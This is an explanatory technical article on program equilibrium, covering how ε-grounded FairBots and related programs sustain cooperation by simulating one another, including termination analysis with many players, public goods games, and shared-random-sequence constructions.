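# Conditional cooperation among many programs that simulate one another

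## How can programs cooperate by simulating one another?

Simulation-based cooperation lets computer programs cooperate in games where self-interested players ordinarily would not. Each program has access to the others' code, runs it, and chooses its own action in response to the result. A small random chance of acting without running the others' code keeps the programs from simulating one another forever. The method belongs to the study of program equilibrium, a branch of game theory that began in the 1980s. For two programs, the theory is short and mostly complete. With three or more, each program has several others to run, and it is much less clear whether the simulations end, how much computation they take, how errors build up as the group grows, and which cooperative outcomes stay stable. The two-program case comes first because every later construction modifies it.

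In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between raising their own payoff by 1 (defecting) and raising the other's by 3 (cooperating). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the code of the other programs as input and outputs its player's action in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, although McAfee and Howard had described cooperation of this kind in the 1980s. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer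 (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such games might involve AI agents with legible source code, smart contracts, and institutions that bind themselves by public rules.

### Comparing code, and why it breaks

Tennenholtz proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

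Unfortunately, "anything else" includes programs that do exactly the same job. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 podcast interview with one of the field's main contributors, gives two examples. In the first, one author leaves an extra space in the file. In the second, one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Either difference makes both programs defect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is much harder when they write their programs at different times, for tasks more complicated than a single dilemma.

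The obvious way to fix text comparison is to make a program respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Researchers usually call this robustness, though the term is still informal. Oesterheld told AXRP that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found it strange that nobody had built the notion into a solution concept, the way Nash equilibrium builds in the absence of profitable deviations. Existing programs of two kinds clearly do better than text comparison. Some search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, an approach that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced. The others run the opponent to see what it does.

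### The ε-grounded FairBot

The simplest program that cooperates by simulation runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the action that the opponent's program returns. This works if one player submits the program first and the other then chooses a reply, because the second player gets cooperation only by submitting a program that cooperates. If both players submit it, program A runs program B, which runs A, and so on, and no call ever returns an action. This problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's programming language, which has no loops and in which every program stops, but programs that can run arbitrary other programs are not guaranteed to stop.

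Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium* (later papers cite it by the date of its journal issue, 2019), ends the regress with a biased coin. The program is the *ε-grounded FairBot*, and it has three lines:

```
1   with probability ε:
2       return Cooperate
3   return opponent(this program)
```

Lines 1 and 2 are the grounding. With a small probability ε, the *grounding probability*, the program cooperates immediately without examining the opponent. Otherwise, line 3 runs the opponent's code with this program as its opponent and returns the same action that code returns.

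Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, and each copy flips its coin by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and runs line 2 if the number is below 0.1. Player A's program draws 0.62, so it goes to line 3 and simulates B's program. The simulated B draws 0.35 and simulates A. This inner A draws 0.04 and returns Cooperate, so the simulated B returns Cooperate, and so does the outer A. B's real move comes from a separate chain with fresh draws, which might end immediately or after thirty calls. The chain's length doesn't affect the outcome, because the last program called cooperates and each earlier one copies that move. Two FairBots therefore cooperate with probability 1.

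The chain reaches a k-th simulation only if the first k draws all miss, which happens with probability (1−ε)^k. At ε = 0.1 the chance of at least 50 simulations is about half a percent, and the chance of at least 100 is below 3 in 100,000. As k grows the probability goes to zero, and this is what *halting with probability 1* means. An endless run of misses is conceivable, but its probability is zero. Adding up the chances that a first, a second, a third simulation takes place, and so on, gives the average number of simulations:

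(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + … = (1−ε)/ε.

That is 9 simulations at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, thought this was wasteful, since a smaller ε means more simulations with the same result. Oesterheld mostly agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise two FairBots, sample the length of the chain directly and skip the simulations.

Only one of the two programs needs the coin. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, states the equilibrium result for two FairBots with different grounding probabilities, each from 0 to 2/3, as long as at least one is above zero. The programs therefore don't have to use the same ε, which already makes this approach much more tolerant than comparing their texts.

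A player cannot cheat a FairBot by submitting a program that cooperates when simulated and defects when the move is real. The simulated program and the real one both receive the FairBot's code and some random numbers, and nothing in that input marks the run as a simulation. The program can randomise its move, but it will then defect as often in simulation as in the real game.

### A repeated game inside a single move

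Tit for tat is a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The FairBot does the same thing within a single move, with each call in its chain corresponding to a round, starting from the innermost. The innermost program acts without having seen a move, as a player does in round one. The program that called it responds to that action, as in round two. The outermost program makes the real move, which corresponds to the last round.

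The real move falls in round t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), which is also the probability that a repeated game lasts exactly t rounds if it stops after each round with probability ε. In an ordinary repeated game every round produces a payoff, whereas here only the outermost round does and the earlier ones are simulated. But a program in the chain cannot determine whether its round is the last, so it cannot plan to defect only at the end.

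Oesterheld turned this likeness into a general method for writing programs for two-player games. The *ε-grounded πBot* uses a *policy* π, a rule for responding to the action a simulation returns. With probability ε, the program plays an opening action without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent once and applies π to the result. If the opening action is Cooperate and π copies the simulated action, the program is the FairBot. Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on, such as how exploitable they are. Tit for tat loses only the first round against an opponent that always defects, and the FairBot likewise cooperates with such an opponent only with probability ε.

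The recipe is quite restrictive, though. A πBot sees only the opponent's last action, so π cannot count past defections or wait for a second one. Filan gives the example of win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own previous move if the opponent cooperated and reverses it if the opponent defected. A πBot can't play this strategy because it has no record of its own previous move.

He also raised a more basic complaint, that the FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting against it would pay more. Oesterheld was unsure how much this matters. Someone who knows the literature and submits an apparently naive cooperator may have a strategic reason. For instance, the submission may be a random draw from a set of programs that check how the opponent treats naive cooperators. A player who wants to exploit the truly naive ones would have to check both what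 the opponent does if the player cooperates and what it does if the player defects. Filan pointed out that checking two things turns the chain of simulations into a rapidly growing tree.

### The linear public goods game

The prisoner's dilemma is awkward for comparing groups of different sizes. A *linear public goods game* scales more easily. Each of n players holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it, and each contribution pays m to every player, including the one who made it. If c_i is 1 when player i contributes and 0 otherwise, player i receives

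(1 − c_i) + m(c_1 + … + c_n).

This is a dilemma because m is below 1 and nm is above 1. Contributing a unit returns only m to the contributor, a net loss of 1−m, but it returns nm to the group as a whole, a net gain. Each player therefore does better by keeping the unit, whatever the others do, but all of them prefer everyone contributing to everyone keeping.

With two players and m = 0.6 the payoffs are:

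| | Other contributes | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| You keep | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Let both players submit ε-grounded FairBots, with contributing in the role of cooperation. (The calculation for this game is the reference's own. It follows the method that Cooper and colleagues apply to a three-player dilemma.) Now player 2 considers a different program. Whatever that program looks like inside, all that matters against a FairBot is the probability q with which it keeps its unit. Keeping gains player 2 an amount 1−m each time, so (1−m)q on average. Player 1's FairBot skips the simulation with probability ε. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, sees it keep with probability q and copies that. Player 1 therefore keeps with probability (1−ε)q, and each time this happens player 2 misses a payment of m. The deviation pays nothing as long as

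(1−m)q ≤ m(1−ε)q, which means ε ≤ (2m−1)/m.

The probability of defecting, q, cancels, so even rare defection is unprofitable. A program that defects one time in a hundred loses exactly as much per defection as one that always defects.

At m = 0.6 the bound is ε ≤ 1/3. With ε = 0.1, a player who always keeps earns 1.06 on average instead of 1.2. With ε = 0.5 the same player would earn 1.3, and cooperation would fail because the FairBot too often contributes without simulating. At m = 0.75 the bound is 2/3, the same as Oesterheld's for the prisoner's dilemma, because multiplying the public goods payoffs by 4 and subtracting 3 gives his payoff table.

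For two players, the condition nm > 1 means that m is above one half, and the bound is then always positive. Some grounding probability therefore works in every two-player version of the game, but it may have to be very small. At m = 0.51 it has to stay below 0.04, so chains average at least 24 simulations. At m = 0.6 an average of two is enough. A player might still choose an ε well below the bound, since every blind contribution to a permanent defector loses 1−m, though this would take more computing time.

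### Which outcomes could programs sustain in principle?

Players might want to stabilise outcomes other than full contribution. To describe which outcomes are possible in general, game theorists use the *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the public goods game, the others hurt you most by keeping everything. Your best reply is to keep your own unit too, which leaves you with 1, so the minimax payoff is 1 for every player, whatever the size of the group. No equilibrium can give a player less than this, because that player could submit a program that always keeps its unit.

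Under a *folk theorem*, every achievable set of payoffs above the players' minimax payoffs can arise in equilibrium. The classic versions concern repeated games, where players keep to the agreed course because the others would punish them later for deviating. Tennenholtz proved one for program games that people play only once. His programs again compare texts. If all the texts match, each program plays its part in the agreed outcome. If player i's text differs, all the others hold player i down to the minimax payoff. The agreed outcome can favor one player over another. In the two-player game with m = 0.6, suppose player 2 always contributes and player 1 contributes three-quarters of the time. Player 1 then averages 1.3 and player 2 averages 1.05. Player 2 would get only 1 after deviating, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. It would not be an equilibrium if player 1 contributed less than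 two-thirds of the time.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem is the natural standard for judging simulation. Cooper and colleagues point out that the original πBot's equilibria do not achieve all the payoffs the theorem covers, even with two players.

A larger difference appears when a third player joins. A program that compares texts can compare two as easily as one, and Tennenholtz's construction works for any number of players. Line 3 of the FairBot, however, handles only one opponent. In a public goods game with three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two programs in turn. The chain of simulations becomes a branching tree, which Cooper and colleagues call a "hydra of simulations", and for small ε it can grow for ever.

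## Do the simulations still end when each program simulates all the others?

The most direct way to extend the FairBot to n players is to keep its coin and have it run everyone else's program. In the public goods game, such a program contributes immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the n−1 other programs and keeps its unit if any of them keeps theirs:

```
1   with probability ε:
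2       return Contribute
3   for each other player j:
4       if program j, run against all the rest, returns Keep:
5           return Keep
6   return Contribute
```

Each simulation on line 4 receives fresh random numbers, so every simulated program flips its own coin. If all the players submit this program, no simulation that finishes can return Keep, because a program that acts without simulating the others always contributes. The whole group would therefore contribute if the simulations finished, but with three players and a small ε, they usually don't finish.

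If ε = 0.1, program A runs both B and C with probability 0.9, which makes 1.8 simulations on average. Each of those starts another 1.8 on average, so the tree averages 3.24 simulations at its second level and about 357 at its tenth. In the two-player chain, each call leads to only 0.9 further calls on average, so the tenth level averages 0.35. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the general result that a program simulating k opponents makes k(1−ε) further calls on average, which exceeds 1 for any k ≥ 2 when ε is small.

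### The chance that a program halts

Even if the average number of simulations grows with each generation, the tree can still die out early by chance. To find out how often this happens, we can treat the calls as a *branching process*, in which each member of a generation independently has a random number of offspring, with the same probabilities for every member. Here the members are running programs, and their offspring are the simulations they start. Each program starts no simulations with probability ε and n−1 with probability 1−ε. The program at the root halts if its tree dies out.

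Let x be the probability that a program halts. It can halt by contributing immediately, which has probability ε. Otherwise it starts n−1 simulations, and all of them have to halt, each with the same probability x. So

x = ε + (1−ε)x^(n−1).

For three players this is a quadratic equation with the solutions x = 1 and x = ε/(1−ε). The solution x = 1 does not by itself show that the program is safe. Francis Galton and Henry Watson made the mistake of relying on this solution in the 1870s, when they studied the survival of family names. As *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) explains, Watson saw that 1 always solves the equation and wrongly concluded that every family dies out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had derived the correct answer in 1845, according to the lecture notes *A random walk among random graphs* (2024).

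The correct answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. Cooper and colleagues show why in the three-player case by building the tree up level by level. Let f(t) be the probability that the tree has at most t levels of simulations. A tree with no simulations has probability f(0) = ε, and after that

f(t) = ε + (1−ε)f(t−1)².

At ε = 0.1 this gives 0.1, then 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110. The sequence climbs towards ε/(1−ε), which here is one ninth, or about 0.111. If one value is no larger than ε/(1−ε), neither is the next, so for ε below 1/2 the sequence never passes that limit to reach 1.

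Each program has about an 89 percent chance of running forever. The three real programs draw their random numbers independently, so all three halt with probability (1/9)³, or about 0.0014. Most of the runs that do halt are also useless as checks on the others, because a program halts with probability 0.111 and halts without simulating anyone with probability 0.1.

A fourth player makes things slightly worse for each program and much worse for the group:

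| Players | Simulations each program starts, on average, at ε = 0.1 | Chance that one program halts | Chance that all halt | ε needed for halting with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | any above 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.111 | 0.0014 | at least 1/2 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.101 | 0.0001 | at least 2/3 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.100 | 1 in 10 billion | at least 8/9 |

The same equation also appears in work on program verification. In *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues (2016) analyse a program that stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself three times, and find that it terminates with probability (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618. Our program has this structure when there are four players and ε = 1/2. All four therefore halt together only about 15 percent of the time, even with such a large grounding probability.

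Cooper and colleagues define payoffs in a program game only for programs that halt against one another with probability 1, so the three-player group at ε = 0.1, which often fails to halt, can't be an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, list termination with more than two players among the problems they had to solve to extend Oesterheld's program.

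A time limit would end the runs, but the program would need a rule for what to do when time runs out. The forum post describes a two-player program, BudgetBot, that gives its simulation one second and defects if it gets no answer. If our three programs did the same at ε = 0.1, at least eight runs in nine would hit a limit somewhere in the tree, and the group would mostly defect. Contributing when time runs out would avoid this, but a player could then exploit the others by submitting a defector too slow for their simulations to finish in time.

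### How large does ε have to be?

The last column of the table comes from the average number of simulations that each program starts, (n−1)(1−ε). The tree dies out with probability 1 if this average is at most 1, and has some chance of growing forever if it is larger. Solving (n−1)(1−ε) ≤ 1 for ε gives

ε ≥ (n−2)/(n−1).

A plot of the right-hand side of the halting equation, ε + (1−ε)x^(n−1), against x shows why 1 is the dividing line. The solutions are the values of x where this curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts above the diagonal, at height ε, and meets it at x = 1, where the curve's slope is (n−1)(1−ε). If that slope is greater than 1, the curve is below the diagonal just before x = 1, so it must have crossed the diagonal at some smaller x, which is the halting probability. If the slope is at most 1, there is no earlier crossing, so the halting probability is 1.

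When (n−1)(1−ε) is exactly 1, the programs halt with probability 1, as *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) shows for branching processes in general. But their mean running time is infinite, because each level of the tree has one simulation on average, and the sum of these averages over all levels is infinite. For this reason, Olmedo and colleagues distinguish halting with probability 1 from having a finite mean running time. The second property implies the first, but not the reverse.

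A process that always ends can still take infinitely long on average. With three players and ε = 1/2, half of all runs end immediately. A theorem by Otter, stated in *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011), gives the probabilities of long runs. About 8 percent of runs involve more than 100 program calls, 0.8 percent more than 10,000, and 0.08 percent more than a million. Each time the length goes up a hundredfold, the probability falls only tenfold, so the rare long runs make the average infinite. Anyone running these programs would therefore want ε to be strictly above the threshold.

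### Why a larger ε does not solve the problem

So why not set ε to 0.6 for three players, or 0.9 for ten? When Oesterheld described the growing tree to AXRP, Filan made the obvious objection that with ε above one half "you're not really simulating much". The public goods game shows how much this matters. (The calculation is the reference's own.)

Suppose one player submits a program that always keeps its unit and the others submit the program above. Each of the others contributes blindly with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the defector along with everyone else, sees it keep, and keeps its own unit too. The expected number of players who respond to the defector is therefore

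(n−1)(1−ε).

When everyone submits these programs, they halt only if each starts at most one simulation on average. Because each program simulates either all the others or none, the average number of programs that catch a permanent defector equals the average number of simulations each program starts, so it can't exceed one either.

One response is often too few. By keeping the unit, the defector gains 1−m, and each player who responds costs it m. Defection therefore doesn't pay if the expected number of responses is at least (1−m)/m. Since that number cannot exceed 1, permanent defection is deterred only if

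m ≥ 1/2,

however many players there are.

With two players this excludes no dilemmas, because the game is only a dilemma when m is above 1/2. With three players it is a dilemma for any m between 1/3 and 1, so the dilemmas with m between 1/3 and 1/2 are excluded. When m = 0.4, for example, everyone gets 1.2 if all three contribute. At ε = 1/2, the smallest value at which the programs halt with probability 1, an average of one other player still contributes when one player always defects. The defector keeps 1 and receives 0.4 on average, for a total of 1.4, so it does better by defecting. To deter it, an average of 1.5 of the other two players must defect in response, which requires ε to be at most 1/4. But at ε = 1/4 each program halts with probability 1/3, and all three halt less than 4 percent of the time.

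Larger groups lose more. Ten players with m = 0.2 would each get 2 if everybody contributed and 1 if nobody did. A defector gains 0.8 and loses 0.2 per response, so deterring it takes four responses. At ε = 8/9 it faces only one response on average, while the other eight players go on contributing. At ε = 5/9 it would face four on average, but each program would then halt with probability about 0.56, and all ten would halt together only about 0.3 percent of the time.

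A player could also defect only some of the time. In the two-player game, the frequency made no difference, but here occasional defectors provoke more responses per defection, because programs respond both to a defection they simulate directly and to a third program's response to it. With three players and ε = 1/2, if one player defects with probability q, each of the others keeps its unit with probability q/(1+q). The defector provokes almost two responses per defection when q is small, but only one when q = 1. Permanent defection is therefore the most tempting deviation, and a group that can deter it can deter the rest.

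The method works for m above 1/2, but leaves little room for error in choosing ε. Ten players with m = 0.6 need an average of at least two-thirds of a response and can have at most one, so ε must lie between about 0.889 and 0.926. Two players with the same m could choose any ε up to 1/3. To halt, the ten programs would also have to contribute blindly about nine times in ten, which makes them poor protection against a defector.

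Cooper and colleagues prove that a program can't get around the limit by simulating the others less regularly, say two of them on some runs and none on others, as long as the calls draw their random numbers independently. If a program starts more than one simulation on average, the halting probability is below 1, whatever rule determines the number. One response is to give up the independence so that the whole tree ends together, as DiGiovanni and Clifton do, and also Cooper and colleagues. But the limit applies only to the number of simulations, and a program can also choose which players to simulate. It could simulate one other player nearly every time instead of all of them rarely, and it might still detect a defector indirectly, by simulating a program that had simulated the defector.

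## Is it enough for each program to simulate one other?

A program that simulates only one other player can't start a growing tree, so its grounding probability can be as small as its author likes. Cooper and colleagues describe two ways to choose that player. The first is to draw a new target at random each time the program runs:

```
1   with probability ε:
2       return Contribute
3   pick one other player j at random
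4   return program j, run against all the rest
```

The second scheme arranges the players in a ring. Player 1's program always simulates player 2's, player 2's simulates player 3's, and so on until the last player's program simulates player 1's. Both schemes keep the coin flip and the copying from Oesterheld's original program and add only a rule for whom to copy.

Each call now leads to at most one further call, so the simulations form a single chain, as they do with two players. The chain ends with probability 1 for any ε above zero, and it averages (1−ε)/ε simulations regardless of the number of players. Ten players with ε = 0.1 need 9 simulations per program on average, whereas ten programs that simulate everybody would almost certainly run forever at that ε.

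Each program simulates only one other, but copying that program's move can still pass along information about the rest of the group. Suppose B always keeps its unit. A's coin misses, and A picks C as its target. The simulated C's coin also misses, and it happens to pick B, which returns Keep. C therefore returns Keep, and so does A, although A never simulated B directly.

### A three-player dilemma

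Cooper and colleagues work out the random-target scheme for a three-player prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and a player who defects keeps 2. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4. This is the public goods game with m = 0.5 and all payoffs doubled.

Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Players 2 and 3 are in the same position as each other, so they both defect with some probability p. With probability (1−ε)/2, player 2's program simulates player 1, which defects with probability q. It is equally likely to simulate player 3, which defects with probability p. So

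p = (1−ε)q/2 + (1−ε)p/2,

and solving for p gives

p = q(1−ε)/(1+ε).

Each time player 1 defects, it gains one unit and loses one unit for every other player who defects in response. Defecting therefore doesn't raise player 1's average payoff as long as 2(1−ε)/(1+ε) is at least 1, which means ε ≤ 1/3. At ε = 0.1, if player 1 always defects, each of the others defects with probability 0.82, and player 1 gets 2.36 on average instead of 3.

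Programs that simulate both of the others can sustain cooperation in this game only at ε = 1/2, where their average running time is infinite. If each program instead simulates one of the others at random, any positive ε up to 1/3 is enough. The frequency q also cancels because each program copies just one action, as in the two-player case.

Cooper and colleagues mention that the ring works here too but give no bound on ε, so the calculation here is the reference's own. If player 1 defects, player 3's program simulates player 1 and copies the defection with probability 1−ε. Player 2's program simulates player 3 and copies the defection with probability (1−ε)². The two probabilities must add up to at least 1, which holds for any ε up to about 0.38.

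### Larger groups

Both schemes extend to n players. (The calculations for larger groups are the reference's own.) With a random target, each of the others picks the defector with probability 1/(n−1) and otherwise picks one of the n−2 remaining players, who are in the same position as itself. So

p = (1−ε)[q + (n−2)p]/(n−1),

which gives

p = q(1−ε)/(1+ε(n−2)).

With ten players and ε = 0.05, a player who always defects makes each of the other nine defect with probability 0.68, so it provokes about 6.1 defections on average. Of these, 0.95 on average come from programs that simulate the defector directly, and the other five or so come from programs that copy another program's response. These copied responses take the random-target scheme past the limit of one response that applied to programs that simulate everyone.

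In the ring, players farther from the defector are less likely to respond. The player whose program simulates the defector directly responds with probability 1−ε, the player behind that one with probability (1−ε)², and so on. The probability falls at each link because a blind contribution hides the defection from everybody further back. With ten players and ε = 0.05, the nearest player responds with probability 0.95 and the farthest with probability 0.63. The expected total is about 7.0 responses, slightly more than with random targets.

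As before, deterring a permanent defector takes at least (1−m)/m responses on average. For random targets this means

ε ≤ (nm−1)/(n−2+m).

The right-hand side is positive in every public goods game that is a dilemma, so every such game has a grounding probability that works, whatever the size of the group. This includes the games with m below 1/2 in which the programs that simulate everyone failed. Three players with m = 0.4 can cooperate at any ε up to 1/7, and ten players with m = 0.2 can do so at any ε up to 0.122.

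However, ε limits the total response to a defector. A program can respond to a defector only if its chain of simulations reaches that player. A chain makes (1−ε)/ε simulations on average, so it reaches at most that many other players on average. Both schemes treat all players alike, so the average number of programs whose chains reach a particular defector has the same limit. At ε = 0.05, the total response therefore never exceeds 19, even among a million players.

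The ring gets as close to this ceiling as any single-target scheme can, because its chain visits every player once before returning to any of them. A random chain often revisits players, which wastes simulations.

How much the ceiling matters depends on what happens to m as the group grows. If m stays at 0.2, four responses are enough at any size, and the largest workable ε for random targets actually rises with the group, from 0.122 at ten players towards 0.2. But often a contribution has a fixed total return that more people have to share. If that total stays at 2, then m = 2/n, and the number of responses needed is n/2 − 1. This soon exceeds what a fixed ε can produce:

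| Players | Responses needed if m = 2/n | Responses at ε = 0.05, random target | Responses at ε = 0.05, ring | Largest ε that works, random target | Largest ε that works, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.600 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 4 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 0.122 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 49 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 0.0102 | 0.0160 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

The upper bound on ε is n/(n² − 2n + 2), or roughly 1/n, for random targets and about 1.6/n for a ring. If every player uses ε = 0.05, cooperation is stable with up to 21 players under random targets and up to 32 in a ring. Bigger groups need a smaller ε, which makes the chains of simulations longer. With 100 players and the largest ε that works for random targets, a chain averages 97 simulations, nearly one for each member of the group. Random mistakes are also more likely in longer chains.

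On these numbers the ring looks better, but it requires the players to agree on an order. If four players who intended to form a ring end up simulating each other in two pairs, a defector provokes at most one response instead of nearly three. The ring also fails if the player who should simulate the defector contributes unconditionally, because then nobody responds. With random targets, ten players and ε = 0.05, one unconditional contributor reduces the response to a permanent defector from 6.1 to about 3.2. That may be too few to deter the defector, but it is much better than none. I therefore expect random targets to be safer for players who haven't coordinated closely.

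### Who defected first?

Both schemes rely on the fact that keeping your unit in the public goods game hurts everyone else, so a program can punish a defector without knowing who it is. But the punishment also hurts the innocent players. With ten players, m = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, a permanent defector gets about 1.58 instead of 2, and the other nine average only 1.26.

In other games, a punishment has to target the right player. Cooper and colleagues construct a three-player example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everybody, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to anyone else. Player 1 can do nothing, punish player 2 by moving 3 units from player 2 to player 3, or punish player 3 by moving 3 units from player 3 to player 2. Player 1's choice doesn't affect player 1's own payoff, so player 1 has no temptation to deviate and loses nothing by punishing. The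 payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 cooperate, and player 1 punishes no one | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects and nobody responds | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 2 defects and player 3 defects in response | 0 | 8 | 8 |
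| The same, and player 1 punishes player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| The same, and player 1 punishes player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Suppose player 2 considers defecting. If only player 3 defects in response, player 2 gets 8, which is more than the 6 from cooperation. Player 1 therefore has to punish player 2 too. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11, as much as if nobody had responded.

Player 1's program runs one simulation and gets back one action. If it simulates player 3 and gets back a defection, that action doesn't show whether player 3 defected unprovoked or player 3's program simulated player 2, found a defection and responded to it as intended.

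The natural schemes in which each program simulates one other work badly when ε = 0.1. In one, players 2 and 3 simulate each other, while player 1 picks one of them at random and punishes that player for any defection. If player 2 always defects, player 1 punishes player 2 in 45 percent of runs and player 3 in 40.5 percent. The transfers nearly cancel, and player 2 gets about 8.2 on average instead of 6. (The figures are the reference's own.)

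Player 1 could always pick player 2 as the target instead. This deters player 2, who would get 5.6 by always defecting, but it rewards player 3 for the same strategy. When player 3 defects, player 2 usually defects in response. Player 1 then punishes player 2 and gives the money to player 3, who averages about 10.7.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of probabilities fixes this if each program runs at most one simulation. Player 2 gains five units by defecting. Even if player 3 always responded, player 2 would lose only three, so player 1 must take away at least two more on average. Player 1 takes three units from player 2 by punishing player 2, but gives three back by mistakenly punishing player 3. The probability that player 1 punishes player 2 must therefore exceed the probability that player 1 punishes player 3 by at least two-thirds.

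If player 1 punishes whoever it sees defecting, and player 3 responds nearly every time, then to deter player 2, player 1's probability of simulating player 2 must exceed its probability of simulating player 3 by at least two-thirds. Deterring player 3 requires the same gap in the opposite direction, so player 1 can't deter both. The required gap gets wider if player 3 responds less reliably. Player 1 would then make fewer mistakes, but player 2 would gain more from facing fewer responses than it would lose from player 1's more accurate punishment.

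The proof also covers the other rules player 1 could follow. Punishing player 2 after any defection, whoever commits it, gives player 3 an incentive to defect, and always punishing player 3 gives player 2 the same incentive. If player 1 punishes the player it did *not* simulate, the same contradiction follows with players 2 and 3 swapped. Choosing between the punishments at random doesn't help either, because they cancel, and the effect is the same as punishing less often.

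This result depends on the limit of one simulation. In this game, player 1 could safely run many simulations, because players 2 and 3 have no reason to simulate player 1, and the calls would form separate chains instead of a growing tree. (This observation is the reference's own.) Suppose player 2 always defects and player 3 is only responding. At ε = 0.1, player 3 would still cooperate in about one in ten simulations. After 50 simulations of player 3, player 1 would have seen at least one cooperation with probability above 99 percent, and would know to punish player 2. A player who defects only some of the time would be harder to identify. This method also fails if the others need to simulate player 1, because every call to player 1's program would then start many more.

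Filan raised the same difficulty in his interview with Oesterheld. A player who sees another depart from the agreed course needs to know whether the other is punishing a third player or defecting first. Oesterheld answered that the newer programs can tell, because they pass their own random numbers into the simulations and can look one step further back to see what the other player was responding to. In the three-player example, player 1 can then punish whichever player defected in the earliest simulated round.

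## How can shared random numbers make all the simulations end together?

Programs that simulate all the others can run forever because each call draws its own random number. If all calls at the same depth shared one random number, a single draw below ε would end every branch of the tree at once, however many there were. Cooper and colleagues build programs that work this way.

The method depends on how programs get their random numbers. Normally a program calls a function each time it needs one. In an equivalent arrangement that Oesterheld described on AXRP, the program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 when it starts, and reads from the list as needed. The program is then deterministic, because the same list always produces the same action. Whoever runs the program supplies the list, so a program that simulates another can choose the random numbers that the simulation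 uses.

Cooper and colleagues give every program two such lists, a *shared random sequence* that is identical for all the players and a private one. In the simplest scheme, a program reads the first number of the shared sequence and acts immediately if it is below ε. Otherwise, the program deletes that number and simulates all the players on the rest of the sequence. The simulated programs do the same, so the list gets one number shorter at each level of the tree, and all the branches reach the first number below ε at the same depth.

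### Looking back over several rounds

The full program, the *correlated ε-grounded πBot*, can also look back further than one round:

```
1   T = how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
2   for t = 1 to T:
3       for each player j, including this one:
4           copy the shared sequence without its first T+1−t numbers
5           run program j on the copy, and record its action for round t
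6   return π(all the recorded actions)
```

Line 1 sets the *time step* T, the number of earlier rounds that the program looks back on. T has the same distribution as the number of simulations in a FairBot's chain, so it averages (1−ε)/ε. If T is 0, the loop doesn't run and π returns an opening action. If T is larger, line 4 shortens the sequence so that the simulated programs have smaller time steps. Deleting one number puts them one round earlier, and deleting T numbers leaves a sequence that starts with the low number, so the simulated programs act immediately. The policy on line 6 can respond to all the players' actions in the simulated rounds, whereas the original πBot responds to a single action by one opponent.

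Suppose A, B and C play the public goods game with ε = 0.2, and the shared sequence begins 0.7, 0.5, 0.1. Their policy is to contribute unless someone kept a unit in a recorded round. The third number is the first below 0.2, so all three real programs have T = 2. A deletes the first two numbers and runs all three programs on the sequence that begins with 0.1. These copies have T = 0, so they contribute without simulating anyone. A then deletes only the first number and runs all three on the sequence that begins 0.5, 0.1. These copies have T = 1, so each first simulates the opening round, finds three contributions, and contributes. A has two rounds of history with no defections, so it contributes too.

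B and C go through the same steps with the same numbers, so all three have the same history. (Many of the runs are duplicates, which programs can avoid by storing results.) The table also shows what happens if B submits a program that always keeps its unit:

| Round | Shared sequence received | T | If all three use the policy | If B always keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simulated | 0.1, … | 0 | All contribute | B keeps, A and C contribute |
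| 2, simulated | 0.5, 0.1, … | 1 | All contribute | All keep |
| 3, real | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, … | 2 | All contribute | All keep |

In the last column, A and C can see from the history that B kept its unit first and that everyone else was responding. Player 1 lacked this information in the game where punishing one player meant rewarding another.

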